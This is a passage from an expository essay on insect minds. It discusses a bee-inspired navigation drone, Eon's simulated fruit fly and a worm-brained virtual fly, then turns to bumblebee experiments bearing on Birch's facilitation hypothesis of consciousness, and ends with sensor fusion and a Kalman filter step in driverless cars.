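The paper's headline figure of 70 per cent for flights of 200–600 m in wind comes from the last two rows. Six out of nine is closer to 67 per cent, but nine flights are too few for the difference to matter. The perfect score on the 17 shorter trips is weaker evidence than it looks, because a drone that failed one time in ten would still have about a one-in-six chance of completing all 17. Wind tilted the drone by up to 30°, which distorted its panoramas, and sun glare also caused problems. The large test field was so bare that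 the team had to put objects on the ground as landmarks.

The 42 kB figure covers the finished network but not its training, which the team mostly did on a laptop. After a referee complained about this, the team showed in the small arena that the drone could train either network on its own computer, even during the learning flight. The referee welcomed the tests but was still "not convinced this is a major conceptual breakthrough" for robotics or biology.

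### What the drone shares with a bee

Bee-Nav and the honeybee solve the same problem in the same order, so the drone is a functional analogue of a homing bee. It also suggests why the last part of a bee's journey home might be more winding. If the bee uses path integration to train its visual memory, errors in that training should have this effect. Ou and colleagues reanalysed recordings of honeybee flights and found this pattern, though they accept that it could have other causes. They suggest disturbing a bee's path integration during its learning flights to see whether its later returns change.

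Bee-Nav is a less clear example of sensory integration than it first seems. On the way home, the drone follows path integration and sight one after the other instead of taking a weighted average of them, whereas insects shift between the two gradually. The network gives no measure of its uncertainty, so the drone can't calculate the weights. The drone does combine the two during learning, when it links each view to an estimate based on its own movement. A box jellyfish does something similar when it links the sight of a stripe to a collision.

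The drone can learn only one home, and it can't recognise that home on arrival. If it gets lost, it doesn't search systematically the way insects do. It also has no cognitive map, a memory of several places that would let it take new shortcuts between them. In Scientific American's *Tiny robot drones learn to navigate the world like honeybees*, the engineer Sean Humbert says drones using Bee-Nav will also need to avoid obstacles and plan routes in cluttered places. Unlike a bee, the drone has no hunger or any other need that could make home matter more at one time than another.

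Some robots have a more insect-like organisation. Lu and Webb (2026), in *An Efficient Insect-inspired Approach for Visual Point-goal Navigation*, built a simulated robot with one module for each of two insect brain regions. The module named after the mushroom bodies, which insects use for learning, has 32,000 simulated cells and two outputs, L and R. Each output starts at 1 and falls when the robot sees something like an obstacle it has hit on that side. The module named after the central complex then calculates

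turn = goal direction − current heading + 180° × (L − R)

If the robot has bumped into a chair on its left and L has fallen to 0.9, a similar chair will make it steer 18° further to the right. The robot performed about as well as recent conventional systems while using a tiny fraction of the computation. It copies the insect's division of labour, but its "central complex" is a line of arithmetic, whereas an insect has a ring of neurons.

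Webb (2020) points out in *Robots with insect brains* that building a robot can also test whether a proposed mechanism produces the insect behaviour it is meant to explain. A successful robot shows that the mechanism could work, but the insect may use a different one.

### A fly's wiring in a virtual body

Eon went much further in copying the brain itself. Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. In the company's video, a virtual fly follows a taste towards slices of banana, stops to clean off virtual dust and then eats.

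Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it works. The brain model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024, has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from the map of a real fly's brain. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. It has a charge, stored as a single number, that rises with excitation, falls with inhibition and otherwise leaks away. When the charge reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the charge resets. For example, if a neuron loses 10 per cent of its charge every millisecond and fires at 10, an input of 0.8 per millisecond will never make it fire, because the charge levels off at 8. An input of 1.5 would take the charge towards 15, so the neuron fires repeatedly.

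Shiu's model leaves out many of the differences between real neurons. According to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, every neuron in the model has the same threshold and the same rate of leakage. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses, made positive or negative and multiplied by one constant that the modellers found by trial and error. A wiring map doesn't contain the true strength or delay of a synapse.

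The virtual body is a separate model called NeuroMechFly, with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a fly. Every 15 milliseconds of simulated time, the program goes through the same loop:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The activity spreads through the brain model.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "groom".
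4. The body moves, which changes what it senses.

Eon acknowledges this system's limits. Controllers in the body model, not the brain model, move the legs, and they learned to walk separately by imitating real flies. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain, but Eon uses only a few, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Eon calls the activity in the visual system "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly changes what the simulated fly does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. Andregg adds that the simulated fly can't form long-term memories, and says its behaviour is 91 per cent accurate without explaining what Eon measured.

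*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that three rules could replace the whole brain model: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same, because the body model already contains these skills. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the body's controllers can turn even badly timed signals into a proper step.

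The brain model still has some value. In earlier work without a body, it predicted which neurons respond to particular tastes and touches, and it identified pathways for feeding and grooming. In Eon's fly, the signal from sugar to eating probably follows a route similar to the one in a real fly, though viewers can't tell that from the video.

The missing parts matter more in a fly than they might in a person. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a newer map that covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of our spinal cord. The map suggests that the strongest influences on a muscle usually come from sensors in the same part of the body, and that the central brain's influence is weak. This fits with the headless cockroaches that learned to hold up a leg. Eon's fly has no nerve cord, so it lacks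 the circuits that control much of a real fly's movement.

A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that the map contains more than 166,000 neurons and that programmers immediately made it run the video game *Doom*. Mineault examined several such demonstrations and found that most don't run a full loop from sensing to movement. One network that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had learned a single track and made little use of its visual input.

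### A worm that walks like a fly

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model that made no biological sense. They gave a virtual fly the "brain" of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs.

The fly's body has 148 sensors that report the angles and movements of its joints. The researchers mixed these signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, including ones that would normally respond to smells. An artificial neural network then turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 motors in the fly's legs. The researchers trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, rewarding it for matching the leg movements of real flies, and never changed the worm's connections. The hybrid learned to walk, and its legs moved very much like a real fly's.

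A little trigonometry shows how this is possible. Suppose that two worm neurons rise and fall in a regular rhythm, a quarter of a cycle apart, so that their activity follows sin *t* and cos *t*. A leg joint has to swing by 3 units, 60° ahead of the first neuron. The trained network can produce that swing by adding the two signals in the right proportions:

3 sin(*t* + 60°) ≈ 1.5 sin *t* + 2.6 cos *t*

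Any other joint that swings smoothly in the same rhythm needs only a different pair of numbers. Real leg movements are more complicated, but 302 neurons provide many more signals to combine. The two original signals contain no information about how a fly walks, so all of it is in the proportions set by training.

Even the rhythm may not come from the worm's wiring. Brunton and colleagues think the activity of the worm's neurons rises and falls because the stepping legs send them rhythmic signals. So they expect a randomly connected network would have done just as well, but they didn't test one, although their referees asked for this control. One referee also objected that real worms produce rhythms when they wriggle, so the training might have found a useful rhythm in the worm's circuits. The same referee suspected that a worm's wiring would be harder to get to steer by sight, or to keep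 track of a heading as the fly's ring of neurons does.

Even without the control, the hybrid shows why lifelike movement may not be evidence of a faithful brain model. Such movement is evidence only if an unfaithful model would be less likely to produce it, and a powerful enough trained network between the brain and the legs can produce it even when the brain model is completely wrong.

How far this applies to Eon's fly depends on how Eon connected the parts. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, but Eon's post describes connections set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. Either way, the fly's skill at walking doesn't come from the copied wiring. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly is not a "full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital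 twin or an embodied model.

One referee asked how Brunton's group could have known their model was meaningless if they had used a fly's brain and connected it sensibly. They could have shuffled the connections and retrained the model. If the shuffled brain walked equally well, the real wiring wasn't contributing to the walking. They could also have looked for activity that nobody had trained the model to produce. If the fly's compass, with its single moving spot of activity, appeared in a simulated brain from the copied connections alone, that would be much better evidence than a realistic walk. Eon's post describes neither test.

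### What each copy has in common with an insect

The three machines resemble insects in different ways.

| | Delft's drone | Eon's fly | Worm–fly hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Goes home like a bee | Walks, grooms and feeds, mostly using skills built into the body | Walks like a fly |
| Computation | Solves a bee's problem by a different method | Probably some of a fly's responses to taste and touch | Probably none of a fly's |
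| Wiring | None | Most of a fly's brain, with simplified neurons | All of a worm's, with the wrong inputs |

Hardly anyone would accept that the hybrid's walk shows experience as much as a real fly's does, or that a walk produced by Eon's controllers following three written rules would. Yet both would follow if outward behaviour were enough for experience. The drone's homing is harder to fake, because it has to work in a real field with wind, but it is still a single ability.

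Suppose instead that computation matters, specifically the kind Barron and Klein first proposed, which models the moving animal in its surroundings and weights that model by the animal's needs. The drone has a minimal model, since it keeps track of where home is, but it has no needs. Eon's fly has a copy of the central complex, but nobody has shown that it works as a compass, and the simulation doesn't include hunger. Eon's fly, as it now runs, arguably meets their criterion less well than a robot vacuum cleaner does.

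If only wiring matters, the hybrid should have whatever experience a worm has, because it contains all of the worm's mapped connections. That is odd, since its smell neurons are receiving the angles of a fly's legs. It would be more reasonable to say that wiring matters because of the activity it produces. A wiring diagram stored on a disk has all the connections but no activity, and nobody thinks it has feelings. But then we need to know whether the simulated activity is like activity in a real brain, which we can't learn from a list of connections.

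### Would a faithful copy feel what the fly feels?

Nobody has yet made a faithful copy of any animal's brain. Such a copy in software is called an emulation, and Cision's *Can software suffer?* quotes the philosopher Anders Sandberg's description of it as a model with "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain". Emulation is more demanding than simulation. A weather simulation gives useful forecasts for only a few days, while a program that emulates an old games console runs every game as the console would, including games its programmer never tried.

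If someone emulated a fly in this sense, most of the reasons for thinking that flies feel something would also apply to the emulation. It would behave like a fly in new situations, and its behavior would have the same internal causes. It would even have a substitute for common ancestry, because its builders would have copied the fly's mechanism, including parts whose purpose they didn't understand.

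In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes his advice to be "better safe than sorry" and assume that an emulated animal might be as sentient as the original, though he doesn't claim to know that software can suffer.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues the opposite, that consciousness belongs to living biological systems and isn't a matter of computation, in an essay summarised in *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*. If so, even a perfect emulation might feel nothing. A common comparison is with a simulated storm, which doesn't make anything wet. The usual reply is that a simulated calculator really does add. So the question is whether experience depends on what a thing is made of, as rain does, or only on how it works, as addition does.

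Neither comparison settles this, but Seth's view fits a difference between real and emulated needs that seems important. A real fly's hunger is part of keeping its body alive, and the fly will die if it doesn't eat. In an emulation, hunger would be a set of numbers, and the program could keep running whatever their values. Someone who thinks experience depends on how a system works could reply that the fly's brain also receives only signals about its energy reserves, and that the emulation would receive the same signals.

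People who agree that only function matters can still disagree about how much detail to copy. According to *What it's like to be a worm*, the OpenWorm project had spent 15 years trying to emulate the tiny nervous system of *C. elegans* and still hadn't finished. One possible reason is that chemical processes inside each cell affect what the worm does. If those processes also matter for experience, a map of the connections between neurons would leave out something essential, even if software can feel.

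A copy of an insect's brain is therefore less likely to have experiences than the insect itself. Suppose someone gives flies a 40 per cent chance of having experiences, and separately gives a 50 per cent chance to the view that the right causal structure is enough, whatever it is made of. They should then give a faithful emulation about a 20 per cent chance. Eon's fly should get much less, because it leaves out so much of that structure. Mineault states flatly that virtual fly brains "are not conscious", which is probably right for the present ones, though we can't be certain.

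A copied brain, like the robots, is poor evidence that insects feel nothing, because we can be confident that a copy feels nothing only if it is crude. If Seth is right that even a faithful copy feels nothing because it isn't alive, that reason doesn't apply to the fly, which is alive.

Andregg says that nobody knows what Eon's fly experiences, and that the company is working to give it a rich environment instead of just a test box. For now, the fly would benefit little from such an environment, because it can't form long-term memories and what it sees hardly affects what it does.

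## Bumblebees and the abilities linked to conscious perception

Unlike Eon's simulated fly, a living bumblebee remembers what it learns, so experimenters can train it in one situation and test it in another. In 2020 Cwyn Solvi, Selene Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Lars Chittka tested whether bumblebees that had learned a shape by touch could recognise it by sight. The Irish philosopher William Molyneux sent a similar question to John Locke in 1688. He asked whether someone born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could also do so by sight after becoming able to see.

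### Cubes and spheres in the dark

The team trained 44 bees, according to BBC Science Focus' *When bees can’t see, the humble bumble can make do with a fumble*. For each bee, one shape held sugar water and the other held bitter quinine. Some bees learned which was which in the light, with a plastic cover that kept them from touching the shapes. Others learned in complete darkness, where they could touch the shapes but not see them. The team then tested the bees in the light or in the dark and measured how much time they spent at each shape. The bees preferred the shape that had held sugar water, whether they were tested with the sense they had used in training or with the other one.

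Bees spent a significantly smaller share of their time with the right shape when they had to switch senses than when they didn't (p = 0.001), so some of what they learned with one sense was probably not available to the other.

The bees weren't following a smell. Cosmos' *Bees are smarter than we thought* explains that the team cleaned the shapes and the test area after training. The team also trained some bees in the dark without letting them touch the shapes, and these bees showed no preference when they later saw the shapes.

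But the bees could have told rounded surfaces from sharp edges without recognising the objects, as the zoologist Ludwig Huber points out in Scientific American's *Bumblebees Solve a 17th-Century Psychological Puzzle*. Solvi's team doesn't know whether they did, Nemo reports in *Like Humans, Bumblebees Can Recognize Objects Through Touch*. An engineer could build a robot that passes the test this way. Its camera and its touch sensor would each output 1 for anything curved and 0 for anything flat, and the robot would only have to learn that 1 goes with sugar. So Chittka's remark that bees can "conjure up mental images of shapes" goes beyond the evidence. A harder test would use two shapes that both have flat faces and sharp edges, such as a cube and a pyramid.

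Bumblebees often learn only what a task requires. Spaethe, Hutzenthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Bees flexibly adjust decision strategies to information content in a foraging task*, trained them on artificial flowers that differed in colour and shape. When the colours were easy to tell apart, the bees learned the colours and later chose at random between the shapes. They learned the shapes as well when the colours were similar, such as teal and blue. A bee that can get sugar by remembering that a sphere is curved may likewise learn nothing else about it.

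Solvi told BBC Science Focus that a bee's senses "come together as some sort of unified representation". Other experiments give this only partial support. *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns* (Lawson, Chittka and colleagues, 2018) found that bees which had learned a cross-shaped or circular pattern of scent preferred the same pattern when they saw it. But *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees* (Harrap, Lawson and colleagues, 2019) found that bees could learn both patterns of warmth and visible patterns, but did not transfer what they had learned from either kind to the other. If a single representation contained everything a bee senses, the warm patterns should have transferred too. Bees may instead have a few links between particular senses.

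Birch raised a different objection in Scientific American. The bees had grown up in a nest full of edges and curves, so they might have learned there how these shapes look and feel. Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) ruled this out for chicks in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*. They hatched chicks in darkness, kept them with either smooth or bumpy objects for 24 hours, and tested them the first time they saw light. Chicks that had lived with smooth objects were more likely to approach the object that looked smooth. Smoothness is a single feature, though, so Huber's objection could also apply here. People seem to need some experience. Five people born with cataracts or similar conditions failed a touch-to-sight test within two days of treatment, but three of them passed about a week later without practising the task.

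If the bees had already learned in the nest which sights go with which textures, their result wouldn't answer Molyneux's question. It would be just as relevant to consciousness, though, because the bees would have learned a link between two senses, and Birch thinks conscious perception may help with this kind of learning.

### Birch's facilitation hypothesis

Birch proposes that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes a cluster of mental abilities easier than unconsciously perceiving it does, if the difficulty of the task and everything else are equal. He calls this the facilitation hypothesis, and it allows for the abilities to be possible without consciousness.

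The hypothesis is false if consciousness has no effect on behaviour, as Huxley suggested when he compared it to a locomotive's whistle, or if it helps only with reporting what one perceives. Otherwise it commits us to very little. Supporters of global workspace theory and of Merker's midbrain theory can both accept it, although they may disagree about which abilities belong in the cluster. Birch hopes to avoid the dilemma of demandingness by not claiming that any set of abilities is enough for consciousness. He compares the abilities to the symptoms of a disease for which there is no blood test. One symptom is weak evidence, but several that regularly occur together are much stronger evidence.

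His three candidates for abilities linked to conscious perception are learning across a gap in time, quickly learning that a rule has reversed, and learning links between senses. The human evidence for the third is inconclusive, as the experiments with hidden lips, names and professions showed. Research on the other two has developed separately.

### Learning across a gap in time

If a puff of air repeatedly hits your eye after a tone sounds, you will eventually blink at the tone. Psychologists call this delay conditioning when the tone continues until the puff arrives, and trace conditioning when a silent gap separates them. Trace conditioning is harder because the brain has to keep some record, or trace, of a tone that has already stopped.

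In the late 1990s Robert Clark and Larry Squire gave people a distracting task during this kind of training and later asked whether they had noticed how the tone and the puff were related. People who hadn't noticed could still learn to blink at the tone if it overlapped with the puff (delay conditioning), but not if a gap separated the two (trace conditioning). According to Birch, two other teams confirmed the result for trace conditioning. But one of them found that awareness also helped with delay conditioning, and some psychologists argue that people never learn such associations without awareness.

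Birch replies that trace conditioning would still be a good candidate even if awareness also helped with delay conditioning. That is true, but he also needs to compare it with a simpler kind of learning that survives without awareness, and delay conditioning is his main example. The evidence that delay conditioning survives without awareness is mixed. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* (2017) notes that people with amnesia who are unaware of the link learn to blink as well as other people do, yet people who understand the link do better than those who don't. This may be because people who expect the puff sometimes blink on purpose.

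Other critics think that trace conditioning is too easy to be a sign of consciousness. *Sea slugs, subliminal pictures, and vegetative state patients* considers three findings that support this objection: nearly all animals are capable of trace conditioning, including sea slugs; people may show it with stimuli they don't consciously perceive; and some patients in a vegetative state show it too. The paper still concludes that it is one of the best tests of consciousness available. *Fishnition* takes the last two findings as reasons to doubt the link with consciousness. The patients are a less clear counterexample, however, because some people with this diagnosis may be conscious but unable to show it.

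These experiments also don't directly test the facilitation hypothesis, which is about consciously perceiving a stimulus. Clark and Squire's distracted participants could presumably hear the tone but didn't know that the puff would follow it. This lack of knowledge may have been a result of their failure to learn the association, not its cause. The distracting task may also have used up the short-term memory they needed to remember the tone. Experiments that hide the tone itself are more relevant, but they have produced conflicting results on whether trace conditioning still occurs.

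Bees can do at least part of trace conditioning. Honeybees learned to expect sugar about five seconds after a smell, though it is hard to be sure that a smell has completely gone. Birch calls this *partial* trace conditioning because the bees connected the two events, but nobody showed that they had learned how long the gap was. In Clark and Squire's experiments, people had to time the blink. The difference matters because an animal could connect the two events using a trace that fades. A trace that halves every second still has about 3 per cent of its strength after five seconds, which could be enough for slow learning. The animal would need something more to respond at the right moment.

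Bumblebees can time intervals. In another experiment, they received two drops of sugar 6, 12 or 36 seconds apart. On average, they began sticking out their tongues about a third of the way through the interval, and did so more often as the second drop became due. This isn't trace conditioning either, because the first event was food rather than a neutral signal such as a tone. But since honeybees can link events across a gap and bumblebees can time one, Birch thinks it is a serious possibility that bees can do both at once.

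Fruit flies can also learn across a gap, and they seem to do it differently from ordinary learning. In vertebrates, some standard forms of trace conditioning require the hippocampus, while delay conditioning doesn't (Dylla, Galili and colleagues, *Trace conditioning in insects*, 2013). *Calcium in Kenyon Cell Somata* (2018) suggests that flies, too, may store the two kinds of memory in different places. Grover, Chen and colleagues likewise found that flies use different mechanisms for the two (*Differential mechanisms underlie trace and delay conditioning in Drosophila*, 2022). These results are encouraging for Birch, because a mask could disrupt one kind of learning and spare the other only if the two differ in some way. They don't show whether flies are conscious of anything during the gap.

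### Learning that a rule has reversed

The human evidence for the second candidate comes mainly from one study. In 2018 Eoin Travers, Chris Frith and Nicholas Shea showed people arrowheads pointing left or right, followed by a target on one side of the screen. Even masked arrowheads sped up people's responses on the side they pointed to. When people could see the arrowheads, they also learned whether the target usually appeared on the side the arrowhead pointed to or the opposite side, and adjusted when the experimenters reversed the rule. With masked arrowheads they didn't adjust within a block of 100 trials. They also didn't learn that a cue had become less reliable, for example when it was right 70 per cent of the time instead of 90.

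This resembles the monkeys' failure to learn from brief stars and has the same weakness, because masking also weakens the signal. Also, an effect that is missing after 100 trials might appear after several thousand.

Bees learn reversals quickly. If blue flowers contain nectar and yellow ones don't, and an experimenter then moves the nectar to the yellow ones, bees switch in far fewer than 100 visits. Bumblebees seem to get faster over a series of reversals, as rats, pigeons, goldfish and octopuses do, while honeybees seem to get slower. Birch doesn't think this difference matters much here, because masking prevented people from learning even a single reversal quickly.

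Rapid reversal doesn't need much machinery, however. Suppose that a program keeps one number for each colour, its expected reward, and updates it after each visit:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value)

Blue starts with a value of 1 and yellow with 0. The experimenter swaps the rewards, and the program visits each colour four times. Blue falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, while yellow rises to 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59. The program reverses its preference within eight visits, using two numbers and one line of arithmetic. Anyone who treats quick reversal as a sign of consciousness in bees has to show that bees don't do it in a similarly simple way.

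### A mask that switches off the whole cluster

Birch accepts that finding all three abilities in bees wouldn't convince a reasonable critic, who would say that the abilities may accompany conscious perception in people but occur without it in bees. So his decisive step is to find something that interferes with perception in bees, perhaps a visual mask or a distracting task, and check whether the abilities disappear *together*.

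In people, experimenters know that a mask works because people say they saw nothing. Bees can't say this, so experimenters wouldn't know whether the mask had worked or whether the abilities depended on consciousness. Birch thinks a single pattern of results could answer both questions. The experimenter would first look for a mask that stops bees learning when there is a gap between the signal and the reward, but not when the two overlap. The same mask would then have to stop rapid reversal learning and cross-modal learning, but not simple learning within one sense.

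| With the mask, bees lose | They keep | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All three abilities | Simple learning | The abilities share something that simple learning doesn't need, and conscious perception is a candidate |
| All three abilities | Nothing | The mask probably blocked the signal altogether |
| One or two abilities | The rest | The abilities don't form one cluster in bees, or the mask disrupts particular tasks |
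| Nothing | Everything | The mask failed, or bees don't need conscious perception for these abilities |

Only the first result would be strong evidence of consciousness, and the others wouldn't be strong evidence against it. Dung (2022) notes that animals can fail a particular test for many reasons unrelated to consciousness.

Even the first result could be misleading if the three tasks are harder than simple learning. Suppose that, without a mask, bees choose correctly 95 per cent of the time after simple learning but only 70 per cent of the time after learning across a gap. If a mask then makes them miss the signal and guess on 60 per cent of trials, their scores will fall to 68 and 58 per cent. In a test of 80 choices, guessing gives a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points, so 68 per cent is clearly better than chance but 58 per cent isn't. The mask would seem to have switched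 off one ability and spared the other, although it weakened both equally. To avoid this, experimenters could make the simple task harder until bees scored 70 per cent on both tasks without a mask. If the mask then left one score at 70 and reduced the other to 50, a uniformly weaker signal couldn't explain the difference.

A distracting task meant to hide a signal from bees would probably have to use the same sense as the signal. Nityananda and Chittka (2015), in *Modality-specific attention in foraging bumblebees*, had bees choose the better flowers while avoiding robotic spiders. The bees couldn't do both when both depended on sight, but they could when smell marked the flowers and sight marked the spiders.

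Camouflage might work better. Chittka and colleagues describe honeybees that couldn't learn to distinguish two camouflaged shapes even after long training, but could tell them apart very accurately after learning the same shapes without camouflage. The display was the same before and after, so an experimenter could check whether learning across a gap, reversal and cross-modal learning all became possible at the moment bees began to pick out the shapes. Greater attention might still strengthen the signal inside the bee's brain, as it might have done in the people who suddenly noticed the hidden stars.

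Whatever the three abilities have in common might be an unconscious mechanism, such as a short-term memory. The shared threshold that Crump and Birch want to look for could also be unconscious. Birch says that a critic who still isn't persuaded is objecting to the use of cognitive science to study consciousness in *any* species. That doesn't seem to follow. In people we can ask whether the shared mechanism goes together with experience, and a critic could accept those answers but doubt that they apply to bumblebees, which are so distantly related to us.

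Birch's last suggestion could help a little with this. He wants to know whether animals that evolve one of the abilities reliably evolve the others too. If they did so in many separate lineages, the cluster would be harder to dismiss as an accident of human brains.

### Opposite cues, opting out and betting

In January 2026, Tamietto and colleagues proposed several more direct tests for bees. One adapts the task in which monkeys responded in opposite ways to brief and longer cues.

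Another approach uses perceptual rivalry. When people are shown a face to one eye and a house to the other, they see the two images alternately, although neither image changes. Flies also switch between conflicting images, and the activity in their visual system changes before their behaviour does. But two groups of neurons that inhibit each other and gradually tire would produce this kind of switching in any brain, and a simple electronic circuit that works the same way would also switch.

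The remaining proposals are to measure confidence. In an opt-out task, an animal can decline a difficult choice. Suppose a bee gains 1 unit of reward for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gains 0.2 by leaving. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering gains it *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, so it should leave whenever *p* is below 0.6.

Clint Perry and Andrew Barron ran a similar experiment with honeybees in 2013. The bees got sugar for right choices and quinine for wrong ones, and they could leave without choosing. They left more often when the task was difficult, which improved their success rate, and they kept doing this in a new task. Chittka and colleagues think the bees may have been judging their own certainty, or may instead have relied on a series of learned associations. For example, a bee that had often tasted quinine after seeing two nearly identical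 patterns could learn to leave when it saw such patterns, without assessing how sure it was.

Experimenters can separate these explanations by repeating the same display. Suppose a bee sees it well on half the trials and is right on 95 per cent of those, but has to guess on the rest and is right half the time. If it always has to answer, it will be right on 72.5 per cent of all trials. If it can leave, and does so whenever it would have had to guess, it will be right on 95 per cent of the trials it accepts. A rule that links leaving to a type of display can't produce this improvement, because the display never changes.

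In the betting version, called post-decision wagering, the animal first chooses and then bets a little or a lot on having been right. Tamietto and colleagues suggest that free-flying bees could show their confidence by choosing between different rewards. A small bet might earn 1 for a right answer and lose nothing for a wrong one, while a large bet would earn 3 or lose 3. The large bet would then be better only when *p* was above 0.6. The most interesting result would be if bees were equally accurate on two kinds of display but bet sensibly on only one. This is roughly what happened with GY, whose bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well on his blind side.

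However, many image-recognition programs attach a probability to each answer, and a programmer could easily make one decline to answer whenever that probability fell below 0.6. So confidence measures may be better evidence of whether bees can monitor their decisions than of whether they feel anything. A bee that couldn't monitor its decisions might still consciously see red or feel pain.

### Bees compared with people who have blindsight

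Tamietto and colleagues also argue that bees' vision may not be like blindsight, because bees can do many of the things that people with blindsight seem unable to do. They predict that bees will distinguish Efron shapes, the rectangles that the patient DB could not tell apart, because bees are good at learning visual patterns. They also predict that people with blindsight will fail the number task that bees can do.

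If both predictions came true, bees would be better than blindsight patients at two visual tasks. That would count against the idea that bees see *just* as those patients do. It would be weaker evidence that bees see consciously, since the patients may fail only because their visual signal is too weak. The contrast would be more informative if the bees could still tell the rectangles apart after researchers had weakened the bees' visual signal so that they located simple targets only as well as the patients did.

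### Could all of this run unconsciously?

Chittka and colleagues rely on a wider range of evidence than Birch's three abilities. In one experiment, bumblebees learned that a blue target on the left held sugar and a green one on the right didn't. They then saw a turquoise target in between. Bees that had just received a surprise drop of sugar flew to it sooner than others, as an optimist might. Honeybees that had experienced a simulated attack became more reluctant to accept ambiguous stimuli. In another experiment, bumblebees repeatedly rolled small balls for no reward, and young bees did so more than older ones. The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* reports that bumblebees have also solved a new task that involved moving objects, without any training on the solution.

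Some critics explain the "optimism" as a change in motivation. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is itself a mental state, so this only replaces one emotional explanation with another. But what we call motivation needn't involve a feeling. A hungry nematode crosses a dangerous barrier because a chemical signal has changed the sensitivity of two of its neurons, and a drop of sugar could change a bee's readiness to approach in much the same way.

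Chittka and colleagues' main argument against the sceptics starts from the common claim that consciousness evolved because it helps with learning, attention and solving new problems. If insects do all these things without consciousness, Chittka and colleagues argue, it is doubtful that people need consciousness for them either, and we would have to explain why evolution didn't make them automatic in us.

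This doesn't follow as directly as they suggest. Bats fly without feathers, but that doesn't make feathers useless to birds. Similarly, consciousness could help people solve problems even if bees solve the same problems without it. Still, if conscious perception is a common way for evolved brains to become flexible, flexible behaviour in bees makes it somewhat more likely that they have it. And sceptics who say that each ability *could* run unconsciously haven't given a reason to think that it does so in bees.

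The abilities are weaker evidence of consciousness if they have a common source. Suppose that someone is initially 20 per cent confident that bees are conscious, and that each of five abilities is 1.5 times as likely in conscious animals as in unconscious ones. If the abilities are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the person's confidence should rise to about 65 per cent. If all five come from one flexible learning circuit, they count only once, and confidence should rise to about 27 per cent. We don't know which case is closer to the truth for bees, but the abilities are unlikely to be fully independent, since many of them involve learning about rewards.

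Chittka and colleagues seem right that the probability of some experience in insects has increased, but it is hard to say by how much. They also describe an experiment that could tell us more than adding to the list. Suppose someone hears the sequence CCCA several times and then hears CCCC. The last note matches the three before it, so it is surprising only to a brain that has learned the whole pattern. In people, the brain's response to this kind of surprise is associated with awareness, while unconscious people still respond to a simple change of note. Researchers have so far tested fruit flies only with simple changes, such as one flash of a different colour.

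## Driverless cars and humanoid robots

Engineers can trace where sensory signals combine much more easily in a driverless car than in a bee, because they wrote the rules or trained the networks that combine the car's signals. Nobody can yet follow what a bee sees and touches through its brain to the place where the two signals meet.

Each kind of sensor provides information the others lack. Cameras pick up colours, lettering and traffic lights, but a single camera measures distance poorly, and a low sun can blind it. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 m, to an object 30 m away and back. Radar does the same with radio waves, which get through fog better than light does. It also measures speed, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. However, radar produces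 a coarser picture. Motion sensors record the car's own turns, changes of speed and wheel rotations.

The program first has to convert all these signals to a common place and time. If the lidar is on the roof, 2 m behind a radar in the front bumper, a wall ahead that is 22 m from the lidar is 20 m from the radar. Timing matters even more, because a car going 30 m per second covers 3 m in a tenth of a second, so a picture that old makes a parked van ahead seem 3 m further away than it is.

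Then the program has to work out which signals belong together. Suppose a bus has a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its back. The camera's software may report a cyclist, while the lidar detects only a flat panel. Averaging the two would be a mistake, just as it would be to average the positions of a dog on the left and a doorbell on the right.

Some driverless cars detect objects separately with each sensor and then match the lists. Others feed all the signals into one neural network at an earlier stage. This early fusion can detect objects that separate detectors would miss. A pedestrian at dusk, for example, might be too dim for the camera's detector and return too few laser echoes for the lidar's, even though the two signals together would be enough. Neurons in a cat's colliculus also gain most from a second sense when each signal is weak.

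### One step of a Kalman filter

Many cars estimate positions with some version of the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It alternates between predicting and correcting.

Suppose a car has just pulled away from a stop line. From its wheels and motion sensors, the program predicts that the car is 10 m past the line, with a variance of 4. The lidar then measures the distance to a lamp post on the car's map, which implies that the car is 12 m past the line, with a variance of 1. The program first calculates how far to move from the prediction towards the measurement:

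gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new position = 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6 m

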